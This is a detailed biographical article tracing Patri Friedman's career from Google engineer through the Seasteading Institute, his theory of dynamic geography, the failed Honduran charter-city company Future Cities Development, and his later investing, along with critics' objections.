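# Patri Friedman: his career from Google engineer to the Seasteading Institute and Pronomos Capital

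## Education, first years at Google and the idea of seasteading, to 2008

Patri Friedman (born July 29, 1976) is an American software engineer, libertarian activist and investor. In 2008 he co-founded the Seasteading Institute, a California non-profit that promotes settlements on the ocean. He now runs Pronomos Capital, which Becker describes in *Building Atlantis*, a 2026 interview with Friedman, as the world's first venture fund for charter cities. The institute, the fund and a failed city company in between are all based on what he and others call competitive governance, the theory that governments would improve if people could easily start new ones and move between them. Friedman has spent more than twenty years trying to put this theory into practice, so it can now be compared with his record.

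A seastead is a permanent dwelling or settlement floating at sea, meant to lie outside the control of existing governments, and seasteading is the building of them. A charter city is a new city that its host state allows to have many laws of its own. A special economic zone is an area where a state changes some rules, usually on tax, customs or labour, to attract business. Zones and charter cities differ in degree. Friedman, a programmer, told Becker that he asks what share of the "codebase" of law the operator gets to write, and that in most zones the share is very small.

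Friedman's family shaped his thinking about government. His grandfather, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Milton Friedman, wanted a government confined to little more than police and courts. His father, the economist David Friedman, argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that a society could do without a state altogether. *20,000 Nations Above the Sea*, a 2009 profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, presented Patri as taking the family tradition one step further. According to *competitive governments on ocean*, a 2012 post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, Milton thought it naive to expect good government without constraints on it, David thought it naive to expect the constraints to hold, and Patri thinks it naive to expect any government to give up the territory on which people could try his father's alternative.

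### Education, poker and Google

Friedman earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Harvey Mudd College in 1998, and then a master's in computer science from Stanford University. Accounts differ on where he got his MBA. A speaker biography from Enap, Brazil's national school of public administration, names Cardean University, as does an interview that the website ExploringGeopolitics published while he was running the Seasteading Institute. Other biographical accounts name the New York Institute of Technology. The *Our People* page of his fund, Pronomos, lists the MBA without a school. Cardean seems the safer answer because the two profiles that name it probably drew on details he supplied. None of these accounts gives a date for the MBA or the Stanford degree.

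He also played poker competitively, and according to Enap he wrote one of the first online poker bots, which play hands automatically. He won prize money four times at the World Series of Poker between 2002 and 2008, and his best finish was 11th in a 2002 event.

Google hired him as an engineer in 2004. He left in 2008 to run the institute with seed money from the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and returned to Google in 2013. It is unclear what he worked on during his first four years there. Pronomos describes the job as coding, and CBS News described him as a software engineer at the Mountain View headquarters, but none of these profiles names a product or team.

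His outside interest in seasteading is much better documented. The blogger Peter (2004), in *Seasteading*, described a talk Friedman gave on it in October 2004, the year he joined Google, and mentioned an existing online book. In 2008 Reason reported that he had been promoting floating communities for several years in the time he could spare from work. He was therefore already interested in seasteading when he joined Google.

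### Gramlich's raft and the joint book

World Wide Words' *Seasteading* traces the word "seasteading" to the Stratton Report, a 1969 US study that proposed leasing submerged land on easy terms to small investors for fish farming and recreation. Friedman encountered seasteading as a political idea in a paper by Wayne Gramlich, a former Sun Microsystems engineer. Gramlich had found the website of the Atlantis Project, also called Oceania, a failed scheme of the early 1990s for a free country at sea. He liked the concept but thought the overhead would make it fail, so he posted a smaller proposal of his own. Prospect dates that paper to 1998, while Gramlich's later writings with Friedman cite it as 1999.

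Gramlich proposed to lash together empty two-litre soda bottles, cover them with black plastic sheeting about five thousandths of an inch thick, and spread soil on top. In an early draft of a follow-up paper, Gramlich, Friedman and House wrote that other projects relied on complicated, expensive flotation and that Gramlich had wanted a scheme so cheap that it was basically free. Readers questioned the raft's seaworthiness, and the three agreed that it would be unlikely to survive even a modest storm. Rich Sowa had built a small bottle island off the coast of Mexico, so the method could work in calm water, but Gramlich later told Reason that on the open ocean it was "just a glorified form of suicide."

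Discover's *Start-Up Nations on the High Seas* traces Friedman's path to Gramlich's paper back to 2000, when he returned from Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert. The Seasteading Institute's *The History of TSI* adds that he was interested in co-housing and in micronations (tiny self-declared states). He found mostly crackpots and failures among the micronations, and Gramlich's small, practical steps appealed to him. The two began to talk online, discovered that they lived a few miles apart, and started writing together.

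In June 2011 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Friedman met Gramlich in 2008 while working at Google, and that Gramlich then introduced him to seasteading. The Seasteading Institute corrected this in its *July 2011 Newsletter* (2011), stating that the two knew each other before 2002, the year they wrote the first online version of their book. The 2004 talk also rules out the newspaper's date.

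That book, *Seasteading*, by Gramlich, Friedman and Houser (2002), remained a work in progress for years. They put every draft online, and Friedman wrote the software that let readers comment on individual paragraphs. They replaced the bottles with a spar, a hollow vertical tube with a ballasted float at the bottom and a living platform at the top. The float sits well below the waves and the platform well above them, so storm waves hit only the thin column in between. Power would come from solar panels, wind turbines and diesel generators, and water from rain and desalination.

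Much of the book is about why earlier attempts had failed. The main reason, according to the book, was that the founders made the first step too large. The Freedom Ship, a proposed vessel a mile long, would have cost $10 billion. Gramlich and his co-authors estimated that a seastead for about a hundred people would cost a thousandth of that, or roughly $100,000 per resident. They planned to begin with a model the size of an aquarium, then build one for a swimming pool, and then a "Baystead" for five to ten people in sheltered US waters. Only after that would 25 to 100 people go to sea. They intended each stage to persuade slightly less committed people to join the next.

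Gramlich and Friedman drew another lesson from Minerva, a pair of reefs near Tonga. In the early 1970s, the Nevada property developer Michael Oliver paid dredgers to pile up sand there and declared a republic. The king of Tonga arrived with a gang of convicts and a four-member band, raised his flag and claimed the reefs. The two men concluded that a new country in a fixed spot will attract the attention of the nearest existing country, so a seastead should be able to move.

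### Dynamic geography

Mobility was also the basis of Friedman's theory that movable land would force governments to compete for residents, which he called dynamic geography. He set it out in an essay, *Dynamic Geography* (Friedman, 2002), and summarised it in the joint book. He dates the essay to 2002, but the surviving text mentions the recent US invasion of Iraq, so he must have revised it in 2003 or later.

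The essay opens with a problem for libertarians. The United States began with liberty-minded founders and a good constitution, Friedman wrote, but its government grew anyway, as did governments across the rich world in the twentieth century. He inferred that small government is unstable, and that neither better people nor better constitutions would fix this because the fault had to lie in the incentives under which governments operate. Friedman and Taylor (2012) later gave an academic version of the argument in *Seasteading*. They called the reformers' position a catch-22 because reformers need competition between governments to get better rules, but try to create that competition by changing the rules.

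To describe the incentives, Friedman treated government as an industry. Its firms are states, its customers are residents, and its products are courts, police, defence, roads and licences. Two features keep this industry uncompetitive:

- **High switching costs.** To change government, a person has to sell a house, leave a job and friends, get through immigration and start again in another culture. A government therefore has to be worse than its rivals by more than the cost of moving before it loses anyone. Friedman compared this to telephone companies whose customers could call only each other: once all your friends are on one network, the company can treat you badly.
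- **High barriers to entry.** All land already belongs to some state, so a newcomer has to win an election or a revolution. Small groups cannot try out a new system, and nobody learns which ones would work.

As evidence, Friedman pointed to two exceptions, company incorporation and ship registration, which customers can buy from a country without living there. He argued that governments do compete for this business and even make a profit. The example supports his point about switching costs, but it is a weaker guide to how states treat residents, because a company registered abroad does not need schools or police from the place of registration.

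Patri Friedman took the remedy from a book by his father, David Friedman. To show the benefits of life without a state, David had asked readers to imagine a world in which everyone lives in a house trailer and speaks the same language. When the president of France announces new military taxes and conscription, the whole population drives away by the next morning, except for three generals and twenty-seven war correspondents. David meant this as a metaphor, but Patri proposed to do it literally, on water.

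Buildings on land can rarely be moved, but even very large floating structures can be towed cheaply. If a city consists of detachable modules, a household or neighbourhood that dislikes its government can leave with its home and workplace, which makes it easier to switch governments. The ocean also lowers the barrier to entry, since a new government can occupy empty water instead of fighting for land. The joint book put the price of a new country at a few tens of millions of dollars. Friedman thought the smallest workable unit might be a single residence or might have to hold 10 to 100 people.

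He also described how residents of a floating city could replace an oppressive government. One platform would detach and anchor a mile away under new rules, and others would follow until the same platforms lay in a new place with a new government. He expected that the threat of leaving would usually be enough. He stressed that the idea didn't depend on the residents' politics and that communists could use it as readily as libertarians.

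Friedman raised some objections himself. One was that a government could physically prevent modules from leaving, and his only reply was that escape would still be more likely at sea than on land. Another was that the ocean is harsh and poor in resources. He answered that Hong Kong and Las Vegas had grown rich with few resources of their own. But both are on land, and people reach them by ordinary roads, ports and airports, so they are weak evidence of whether good rules can pay for the extra cost of living at sea.

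Outside critics challenged the mechanism. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Patri Friedman on competitive government*, accepted that the system would work if people already lived under it. He saw a problem with getting there, because the switching costs that make governments lazy also keep people from moving to a new one. The book's small stages partly address this, but they need a steady supply of pioneers willing to accept discomfort. Timothy B. Lee, in *The Problem with Seasteading*, agreed that the threat of exit disciplines employers, landlords and shops, but argued that dynamic geography rests on a misunderstanding of how mobility, wealth creation and government power are related.

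Friedman's own telephone example suggests a related weakness. If the main difficulty of leaving is losing friends, customers and colleagues, a floating house removes only part of that difficulty unless the neighbours agree to leave too.

### The law of the sea

Dynamic geography needs a place that no state already rules, and Friedman looked for one in maritime law. A coastal state's powers shrink with distance from shore. Within 12 nautical miles, its territorial sea, it has nearly the same authority as on land. Between 12 and 24 miles, it can enforce laws on matters such as customs and immigration. In its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 miles, it controls the fish, the oil and the energy in the wind and currents, and it can regulate artificial islands and installations, though foreign ships may pass freely. The high seas begin beyond 200 miles.

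Accounts of seasteading differ on whether the distance that matters is 12 or 200 miles from shore, and much depends on whether a seastead counts as a ship. Gramlich and colleagues thought that an anchored platform would be an installation, which the coastal state could regulate anywhere within 200 miles, while one that keeps moving under power would be a ship. They were unsure how the law would treat a drifting platform. Jorge Schmidt, the institute's legal adviser, told Reason in 2009 that he approved of going beyond 12 miles and leaving the resources of the wider zone alone. Friedman was more cautious, telling ExploringGeopolitics that a seastead should lie 200 miles out or have an explicit agreement with the coastal state. The distance matters commercially because a platform can expect visitors and cheap deliveries 12 miles from a city, but mostly not at 200.

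At either distance the seastead would need a flag. A ship in international waters is subject to the law of the country that registers it, and any nation's warships may board an unregistered vessel. Some countries, including Panama and Liberia, sell flags of convenience, which are registrations for ships whose owners have no other tie to the country. Gramlich and colleagues quoted a 1984 guide that put the fee at a few thousand dollars a year or less. Any country can offer a flag, and a shipowner can change registration from year to year. Friedman told Becker that this was already a competitive market in sovereignty. He expected seasteads to start with flags of convenience, move on to flags backed by an explicit treaty, and eventually fly none.

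The joint book acknowledges that a flag offers little protection. Only states have rights in international law, so a seastead's residents could not object to a search. The book quotes a US court ruling that cited an earlier drug case, in which the flag state consented five years after the offence. A registry might also drop a client that embarrassed it, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

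They proposed that seasteads compromise. Seasteads would not ask for recognition or a seat at the United Nations, and they might have to ban drug exports and give up strict bank secrecy. This need to compromise is in tension with the theory, because a household can tow its platform away from a bad government next door but not out of reach of a large navy. They conceded that seasteads would "have no chance" against the major powers in the short term.

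## Founding and running the Seasteading Institute, 2008–2011

By early 2008 Friedman and Gramlich had a book and a theory but no money to build anything. Their first large donor was Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor who ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital.

Accounts of how Thiel and Friedman met differ in detail. According to Reason's *Homesteading on the High Seas*, published about a week after Thiel announced his grant, Clarium employees who liked Friedman's blog arranged a dinner for the two. Ajay Royan, a Clarium principal who joined the institute's board, told the magazine that Thiel knew Milton Friedman and that people at the firm had been debating how to get "a freer space for people to function in." In a longer Reason feature the following year, a job interview at Clarium soon turned into a meeting with Thiel. The Seasteading Institute's own history credits Jeff Lonsdale, who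 noticed Friedman and Gramlich's seasteading blog and told his brother Joe and Royan. The three took the project to Thiel, who met Friedman and Gramlich before agreeing to fund it.

All three versions begin with a blog and someone at Clarium who passed the idea on. The interview and the dinner may have been two steps or two descriptions of one occasion. The dinner is better supported, because Reason reported it within months and interviewed someone involved.

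The Seasteading Institute announced its launch on April 15, 2008, with Friedman as executive director and a $500,000 pledge from Thiel. It planned to recruit future residents, study what seasteads would need, and build one based in San Francisco Bay that could also travel in the open ocean. Thiel predicted in the announcement that "the nature of government is about to change at a very fundamental level." Joe Lonsdale, also of Clarium, became chairman. Friedman left Google that July. Later accounts sometimes call Thiel a co-founder, but the launch announcement presents him as a donor and the project as a continuation of Friedman and Gramlich's work.

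### Staff, conferences and a floating hotel

The institute was small. In 2009, Reason reported that it had two part-time employees besides Friedman, who drew a salary, and Gramlich, who did not. The Mountain View Voice, a local paper, later reported three staff and three interns in a Palo Alto office. The institute rented the office for $500 a month from Palantir, a software company where Joe Lonsdale was an executive. Eight people signed the institute's *2009 End Of Year Email*.

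About 50 people came to the institute's first conference, at a hotel in Burlingame, California, in October 2008. Most were American men who worked in computing and held libertarian views. The Reason journalist Brian Doherty, who attended, noticed that few had any experience at sea. Many told him they would not live on the first small seasteads and would wait until life offshore was more comfortable or they could pursue their careers there. This was a problem because the plan depended on each stage attracting residents for the next. The second conference, in San Francisco in September 2009, drew more than 80 people, and its speakers included Thiel and the Stanford economist Paul Romer.

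The institute's largest early project was ClubStead, a design for a seven-storey floating hotel and casino with room for 200 guests. It commissioned the design from Marine Innovation and Technology, an ocean engineering firm. Large dumbbell-shaped floats would hold a platform 400 feet square above the waves. In *We have a final cost estimate for ClubStead!*, the institute estimated the cost at $95.3 million, including generators, thrusters, fresh water and sewage, or about $258 per square foot for 368,200 square feet. It compared this with median house prices of $517 per square foot in San Francisco and $819 in Palo Alto.

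The institute soon added that the figure left out some assembly and deployment costs. Friedman gave a figure of about $300 per square foot in the April 2009 annual report, according to *The Seasteading Institute's Annual Report (from last April)*, a post by the economist Robert Murphy on Consulting by RPM. The Mountain View Voice reported $310 per square foot, or $110 million in total. Readers of the original post objected that a house price includes the land around the house, and that the estimate ignored running costs. Both objections are sound, and they make the comparison with Silicon Valley housing much less favourable to seasteading.

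Another reader asked what a $100 million hotel had to do with starting small. Even at the lowest estimate, ClubStead would cost more than $475,000 per guest, compared with the $100,000 per resident planned in the joint book. The institute reported in *April Highlights* (2009) that its next design would be much more incremental, most likely a seastead for a single family.

The institute then turned to ships. Friedman had told Reason that ships were cheap and had a settled legal status, but were too old-fashioned to inspire people. At the 2009 conference, Mikolaj Habryn, a Google engineer, estimated that a 381-foot cruise ship with beds for 500 would cost $8.5 million, or $17,000 per bed. In the Seasteading Institute's *July 2010 Newsletter*, Friedman wrote that the first seasteads would probably be ships and that this had lowered his estimates of time and cost.

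The rest of the institute's work was mostly research and publicity:

- **Engineering.** It published seven reports on ClubStead, and in 2011 a study by the naval architect George Petrie that compared ships, barges and semi-submersible platforms for 100 to 5,000 residents.
- **Law.** Volunteer lawyers hoped to release a paper in May 2009, but the Seasteading Institute announced its first legal research paper only in July 2011.
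- **Business.** A contest for seastead business plans drew more than 40 entrants, and the Seasteading Institute awarded the $5,000 first prize to a venture called Delishus Fishes.
- **Publicity.** In the first half of 2010 alone, Friedman gave 12 talks in five countries to more than 600 people.

In July 2010, Friedman wrote that basic research was the institute's most important work, and that it had been a "significant mistake" to let fundraising and a festival delay it.

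### Ephemerisle

The festival was Ephemerisle, which Friedman conceived as a floating version of Burning Man. He told Reason in 2008 that few people would give up their current lives to move to the ocean, but many might come for a week's holiday, which could grow until it became permanent. He hoped to hold the first one in international waters in the summer of 2009. According to CBS News, the institute later planned to hold it in San Francisco Bay instead, followed by a gathering in the Pacific in 2010.

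The first Ephemerisle took place in October 2009, well inland in the Sacramento River delta, where the water was four feet deep in places. McCullagh (2009) reported in *"Seasteaders" Take First Step Toward Colonizing The Oceans* that about 125 people attended. Some rented houseboats, while others built platforms from plywood, rope and empty maraschino cherry barrels. Construction ran about a day late. Chris Rasch, a programmer who helped build one of the platforms, said they were unsuitable for the open ocean but gave people who had never been on the water a safe place to learn.

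The institute cancelled the 2010 Ephemerisle festival because of the cost of insurance, and supporters organised their own. They ran it again in 2011 with about twice the earlier attendance and more than a dozen boats, including two that the institute brought. Ephemerisle succeeded as a festival but did not lead to the high seas as Friedman had planned. He had expected it to move outward by stages, but the organisers were still meeting in the delta at the end of 2014.

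### Where the money came from

The San Francisco Chronicle article that misdated Friedman's first meeting with Gramlich also reported that Friedman had secured more than $2 million in venture capital to build a floating nation. The institute corrected this too, saying the money was donations for research and for building a movement. About 70% had come from the Thiel Foundation. More than 250 other donors gave the rest, and about a dozen of them gave over $10,000 a year.

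By those figures, Thiel's foundation had given at least $1.4 million. *Sea View*, an article in Standpoint magazine from about the same period, put his contribution at almost $1.8 million. That would fit the institute's percentage only if total donations were closer to $2.6 million.

Friedman tried to broaden this support, with limited success. The institute put off further fundraising until August 2009, when it received the tax-exempt status that makes donations deductible. For 2010, the Thiel Foundation offered to match up to $250,000 from other donors. By July those donors had given $122,000, but $100,000 of that came from one man, Jim von Ehr. Friedman estimated that fundraising had taken about 75% of his time that year.

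### The case against advocacy

In his 2009 essay *Beyond Folk Activism*, Friedman explained why he preferred building to arguing. It was the lead essay in an online debate that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, hosted on Cato Unbound. He called the advocacy that most libertarian groups practise "an utter waste of time" and included some of his own past efforts in that criticism.

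Friedman called people's habit of responding to politics by complaining and building coalitions "folk activism," and he traced it to human evolution. In a band of hunter-gatherers, someone who disliked how the group shared its buffalo meat could change the rule by winning over a few dozen allies. People still respond this way, although success now requires tens of millions of allies.

He also thought that persuasion was aimed at the wrong target. In his account, policies follow from a country's institutions, and institutions follow from the conditions under which all states compete, so arguing for a better policy is like complaining about a price while forgetting supply and demand. He saw no solution in elections either. He cited surveys in which at most 16% of people held libertarian beliefs, and noted that Ron Paul, a popular libertarian candidate, had won 1.6% of the delegates to the 2008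 Republican convention.

Friedman argued that working examples would do more than written arguments. He said Hong Kong had done more for free markets than millions of words of academic papers, and that a small group could start a new society without first converting a nation. He added that technology changes behaviour more than rhetoric does, giving the example of contraception, which he said had slowed population growth far more than campaigns for smaller families. Seasteading applied both lessons. He conceded that it was "far from certain to succeed" and said two of the greatest risks were interference by states and the cost and danger of the ocean.

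Several critics replied that ordinary politics had achieved more than Friedman acknowledged. Doherty, in *The Many Paths to Libertarianism*, listed lower taxes and tariffs, the deregulation of trucking and airlines, and medical marijuana in some states. He explained folk activism more simply, arguing that talking and writing take much less effort than building institutions. He added that seasteading needed advocacy too, because Friedman had to persuade people to uproot their lives. In *Patri Friedman on "Seasteading" and the Supposed Failure of Libertarian Political Activism*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin cited Friedman's grandfather Milton, who had played a key role in ending the military draft. Dan Greenberg, a state legislator in Arkansas, urged libertarians to run for office.

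Jason Sorens was more sympathetic. He had founded the Free State Project, which aims to move 20,000 libertarians to New Hampshire, and in *Leveraging Institutional Change* he agreed that having the right ideas had not been enough, but he had doubts about the economics. He argued that much modern growth comes from the advantages of large cities, usually those with a million or more residents, and that a seastead would take a long time to reach that size.

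Thiel also contributed an essay. He wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible," and counted votes for women among the developments that had made libertarian politics harder. The remark about women's votes drew the strongest reaction in the debate, and he added a note saying that no one should lose the vote. He considered seasteading technology less certain than the internet but much more realistic than space travel.

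The more serious objection was that states would not leave seasteads alone. Friedman had argued that bad incentives make governments impossible to reform. Somin replied that the same incentives could lead them to crush a seastead, especially one that drew away productive citizens and capital. Sorens expected economic sanctions rather than force, and pointed to the pressure G20 governments were then putting on tax havens. The international lawyer Chris Borgen had raised a related problem in *Seasteading: Constructed Sovereignty?* (2008), on the blog Opinio Juris. A country that sold its flag to a self-declared new nation would have to answer for what happened there, so it would find the deal much less attractive than registering a cargo ship. Borgen advised seasteaders to stop talking about sovereignty and negotiate a free-trade zone with an existing state.

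Friedman softened his criticism of advocacy. In *The Importance and Limitations of Groundwork* he acknowledged that libertarian organisations had created the community from which the institute drew its support. In *Seasteading and Its Critics* he admitted that he "went too far" in calling advocacy useless. He still believed that it could not bring about a free society within his lifetime, and that even his grandfather had needed successful examples to point to. He replied to Greenberg in *The Old View* that if the United States scored 5 out of 10 for freedom, he wanted at least an 8, which a few libertarians in state legislatures would not deliver.

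He replied to concerns about state interference that the United States intervenes abroad over only a few things, such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, anonymous banking and drug exports. He argued that a seastead that banned these could keep most other freedoms. If states would not tolerate even that, he wrote, "then nowhere is safe."

This answers the fear that a seastead's conduct would provoke a navy, but not Somin's point that its success alone might do so. A settlement of fifty people wouldn't threaten any government's tax revenue, but a large one might, and Friedman's theory needs seasteads to grow large enough for governments to notice the loss of residents. The tax havens Sorens cited also pose a problem, because they were under pressure over their banking laws, and offshore finance is an obvious business for a seastead.

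Doherty thought the dispute about advocacy mattered less than whether Friedman could launch a viable seastead. Friedman had set himself the same test in his essay by arguing that examples persuade people when words do not. By mid-2011 the institute had produced reports, talks, contests and conferences, but had not launched a seastead.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Friedman and the institute gave several dates for the first seastead, and missed all of them.

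The earliest deadline was for a prototype in San Francisco Bay by 2010. The institute named the bay in its launch announcement and in *Vote With Your House* (2008), but gave no date in either. The deadline comes from Wired, which reported in May 2008, in a passage Borgen quoted, that the institute planned to put a prototype in the bay within two years. In about 2009 Friedman told the Mountain View Voice that he hoped to build one there within two years, so the date had already slipped. No prototype followed, and in July 2011 the institute stated that it had no official plans to construct a seastead.

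The annual report of April 2009 contained a second forecast. According to Murphy's summary, Friedman predicted that Ephemerisle would have at least ten full-time residents, and possibly hundreds, within five years. In April 2014, Ephemerisle was still a summer festival.

The third is harder to date. Standpoint reported that a prototype was "pencilled in for 2014," but the institute's own target was 2015. Its *November 2009 Newsletter* announced the plan as the Poseidon Project, a settlement that would have at least 50 full-time residents, support itself economically, be politically independent (under the law of the sea or by contract with a host country), and be able to grow into a city of 20,000. Friedman gave McCullagh the same year and number of residents.

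At the end of 2014, Randolph Hencken, by then the institute's executive director, was still looking for a country to host a first floating city. He wrote in his year-end letter that the institute would build the city once it had an agreement. The institute therefore missed its 2014 target and, with no host or site, its 2015 target too.

Friedman was more cautious about the long run than about these dates. He told Reason that even on optimistic assumptions, it would take several decades before he could say he had changed the world. But he had set the near-term targets himself, and the institute had far too little money to meet them. Its preliminary estimate for Poseidon was $20 million over six years, excluding the seastead itself, which investors were supposed to pay for. The institute raised little more than a tenth of that sum in its first three years. In July 2010 Friedman told supporters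 that the institute's role was to create the conditions for others to build seasteads, and a year later he handed over its management so he could start companies himself.

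## Leaving the institute, Honduras and a return to Google, 2011–2019

Friedman announced his resignation as executive director in the Seasteading Institute's July 2011 newsletter. He wrote that his talents lay "in seeing possibilities and starting initiatives," and that seasteading now needed companies as well as research. The institute would continue its studies and recruitment while he started businesses to give people the benefit of better laws. He remained chairman of the board, spokesman and strategic adviser, and kept working on a book about seasteading.

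Michael Keenan took over as president, with Randy Hencken as senior director. In his first letter to supporters, Keenan (2011) introduced himself as a New Zealand software developer who had volunteered for years and flown from Europe for the first conference. Two other staff members, Max Marty and Dario Mutabdzija, left to start Blueseed, a company that planned floating offices for technology firms in international waters off San Francisco.

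Keenan told supporters that Friedman was leaving for a "seasteading-related venture." Within weeks, Friedman co-founded a company to build cities on land. He had probably been considering this for months. Isegoria's *Honduras shrugged* (2011) quotes an Economist article reporting that he spoke at a conference in Guatemala that April with Michael Strong and Kevin Lyons, two entrepreneurs who were about to start a similar company.

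### Why he turned from sea to land

Friedman gave his fullest explanation fifteen years later, in his interview with Becker. He said that a ship's owner can choose among the laws of many countries, but that everything costs more at sea, and he repeated an old joke that a boat is a hole in the water you pour money into. He also said that a city on land can protect itself in other ways.

His example was The World, a cruise ship whose passengers own their apartments. He recalled that the cheapest ones had cost about $50,000 a year to run, roughly a sixth of the purchase price, which implies a price of about $300,000. Economists compare a yearly cost with a one-off price by dividing the yearly cost by a discount rate, which gives the sum needed today to cover it forever. At the 5% rate Friedman suggested, the running costs are equivalent to $1 million today, about 3.3 times the purchase price.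 For a house on land that cost 1% of its price to run each year, they would add only a fifth of the price.

The result depends little on the discount rate, because the running costs outweigh the price at any rate below about 17%. The ratio of one sixth is less reliable. Friedman was quoting from memory, and The World is a luxury ship that travels the globe, so a moored platform should need less fuel and fewer crew. But even at a third of that ratio, the platform's running costs would still slightly outweigh its price. The institute's estimate for ClubStead, its floating hotel, had left out running costs.

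Hencken told Reason that the institute also decided against the open ocean in 2012 because "we didn't have a billion dollars to build a floating city." Conan reported in *Pacific News Minute* that Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor, left its board in 2011 and later called floating cities on the open sea not yet feasible. But the idea still attracts wealthy backers. In November 2026, Dent reported in *Palmer Luckey says his SLAB seastead is 'way cooler' than a floating data center* that Luckey, a technology entrepreneur, was promoting a seastead of his own.

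Friedman's second reason was what his movement calls the cold start problem. Cities are useful because many people already live and work in them, which a new city cannot offer its first residents. He told Becker that it is hard enough to get people to move to Próspera, a charter city on a Caribbean island with water, electricity and internet access, and harder still to get them to move out to sea. New cities also need jobs from the start, but better laws take decades to raise incomes.

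Kling had made much the same point about switching costs, and many people at the institute's first conference had said they would wait until life offshore was more comfortable. Friedman may have felt the same. A reader who commented on Keenan's letter recalled a video in which Friedman said he would not live on a seastead until it had more than a thousand people, although his plan required pioneers who would move sooner.

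These explanations date from long after the move. In 2011 Friedman wrote about his talents and the need for companies, not the cost of building at sea. His new company's founders later described Honduras as a "compelling and urgent opportunity," and the chance to build there probably mattered at least as much as the cost of building at sea.

Friedman gave up the main mechanism of dynamic geography when he moved to land, because residents of a charter city cannot tow their homes away from a bad government. He now relies on contracts and international arbitration. If a state breaks its agreement with a company, the company can sue before an international tribunal. If the company wins, other countries can seize many of the state's assets on their territory. This protects investors better than residents, since damages paid to a company do not restore the laws that people moved there for. It also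 gives little protection to a company whose host government has not yet signed a binding agreement, which was Friedman's position in Honduras.

### Future Cities Development

The Honduran programme drew on the work of Paul Romer, the economist who had spoken at the institute's 2009 conference. Romer proposed that a poor country set aside empty land for a new city, import the laws and institutions of a better-governed country such as Canada, and let people from anywhere move in.

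Honduras created the programme's legal basis in stages, so accounts date it differently. According to HuffPost's *Private Cities in the Jungle*, the Honduran Congress passed a constitutional amendment in February 2011 allowing special development regions (REDs, from the Spanish initials), and in July passed a statute setting out how they would be governed. Future Cities Development's closing statement (2012) gave only the July date and put the vote at 126 to 1.

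Friedman and his partners founded Future Cities Development that August. Reason's *Seasteaders Take to the Land in Honduras* quotes a Fast Company report that the company would probably act as master developer, planning a whole city and its legal system. The founders took Hong Kong and Singapore as models and argued that secure property rights and light regulation would attract investment and create jobs. In September, Friedman, Strong, Lyons and the president of a Guatemalan university also launched a think tank, the Free Cities Institute.

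The company signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with the Honduran government in 2011. Pronomos dates it to 2012 in its biography of Friedman, but Fast Company had reported by early December 2011 that the company had signed and would start building the next year. On December 10, The Economist wrote that two start-ups, Friedman's company and the Free Cities Group run by Strong and Lyons, had "already signed."

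The later date may come from a separate agreement that Honduras announced in September 2012. Honduras Culture and Politics' *Agreement for model city* (2012) identified the investor as MKG Group, represented by Strong, and mentioned Friedman's company only as another group that claimed to be involved. Pronomos also describes Friedman's memorandum as the first for a modern charter city, but The Economist's report suggests he should share that distinction with Strong and Lyons.

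Some Hondurans objected to the secrecy. In a statement published in English by Solidarity Collective, OFRANEH, an organisation of the Garifuna, an Afro-Indigenous people of the Caribbean coast, complained that the government had told the public nothing and that the news had come from a British magazine. The founders spoke of building on "empty land," and in September 2012 the Honduran side promised to use depopulated areas. Honduras Culture and Politics replied that none of the three regions under discussion was completely vacant, and suggested that the promise meant areas without powerful landowners or large cooperatives that might protest.

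By then the programme was in trouble. CityLab (2012) reported that the government had excluded its Transparency Commission, an oversight body that included Romer, from its agreements with developers, raising fears of corruption. Romer believed he was running the commission, but the government disputed that it had ever been formally set up. According to Reason's *Another Blow to the Cause of Honduran "Free Cities"*, the government had also failed to set the boundaries of any zone or appoint a governor. Whatever the courts decided, Friedman's company therefore had no site where it could start building in 2012.

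In early October 2012 a five-judge panel of the Supreme Court ruled against the RED law, and on October 18 the full court declared it unconstitutional by 13 votes to 2. Future Cities Development closed the next day, about fourteen months after it began. Its investors had required substantial progress within a year, and the founders returned the remaining money. They wrote that free cities were still the most promising way to reduce world poverty and that they expected other countries to try similar programmes.

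One reader responded that Friedman should have stuck with seasteading because the Honduran government was unreliable. The objection has some merit, because building on land spared him the cost of building at sea but required a government to grant the city its powers and then keep its word. Honduras never granted the city those powers.

Honduras soon tried again. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera*, Congress dismissed four Supreme Court justices who had opposed the government and replaced them with supporters. In 2013 it passed a new law creating ZEDEs, zones with wide powers to write their own commercial law. The new version stated more clearly that the zones remained under Honduran sovereignty, and the reconstituted court approved it. Próspera was founded under this law. Becker credits Friedman's company with the "first sketch" of a modern charter city, but not with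 any part in the ZEDE law, which came after the company closed.

After the dismissals, critics could say that the zones existed only because Congress had changed the court. Xiomara Castro made opposition to the zones part of her successful presidential campaign, and Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 6/27/22* (2022) reported that her government repealed the law in April 2022.

### Google, investing and the institute without him

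According to Enap, Friedman returned to Google as an engineer in 2013 and stayed until the summer of 2019. His engineering work in this period is as poorly documented as in his first. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Hottest New Thing in Seasteading Is Land* says he worked at Google during his "Seasteading Institute years," but this must refer mainly to his time as chairman, not to his years as full-time director.

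Since 2011 he has also run a small angel fund, which Pronomos calls ZIG and Enap calls Zarco Investment Group. Pronomos lists two of his personal investments, one in 2009 in Palantir, the software company that rented the institute its office, and one in 2011 in Matterport, which makes 3D scans of buildings. Palantir went public in 2020 and Matterport in 2021. Neither biography gives the amounts he invested or earned, and he chose which investments to list, so his record as an investor can't be judged from these two successes.

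The book Friedman had been writing when he resigned came out in 2017, with Joe Quirk, the institute's communications director, as its main author. In 2011 Friedman had planned to call it *Seasteading: How Ocean Cities Will Reinvent Politics*. The published subtitle was much longer and began *How Floating Nations Will Restore the Environment*, and much of the book is about fish farming, seaweed and clean energy. Reason's *Seasteading in Paradise* noted that the book doesn't discuss competitive governance at length until page 183 of 346. Friedman told the magazine that competitive governance was still the long-term purpose.

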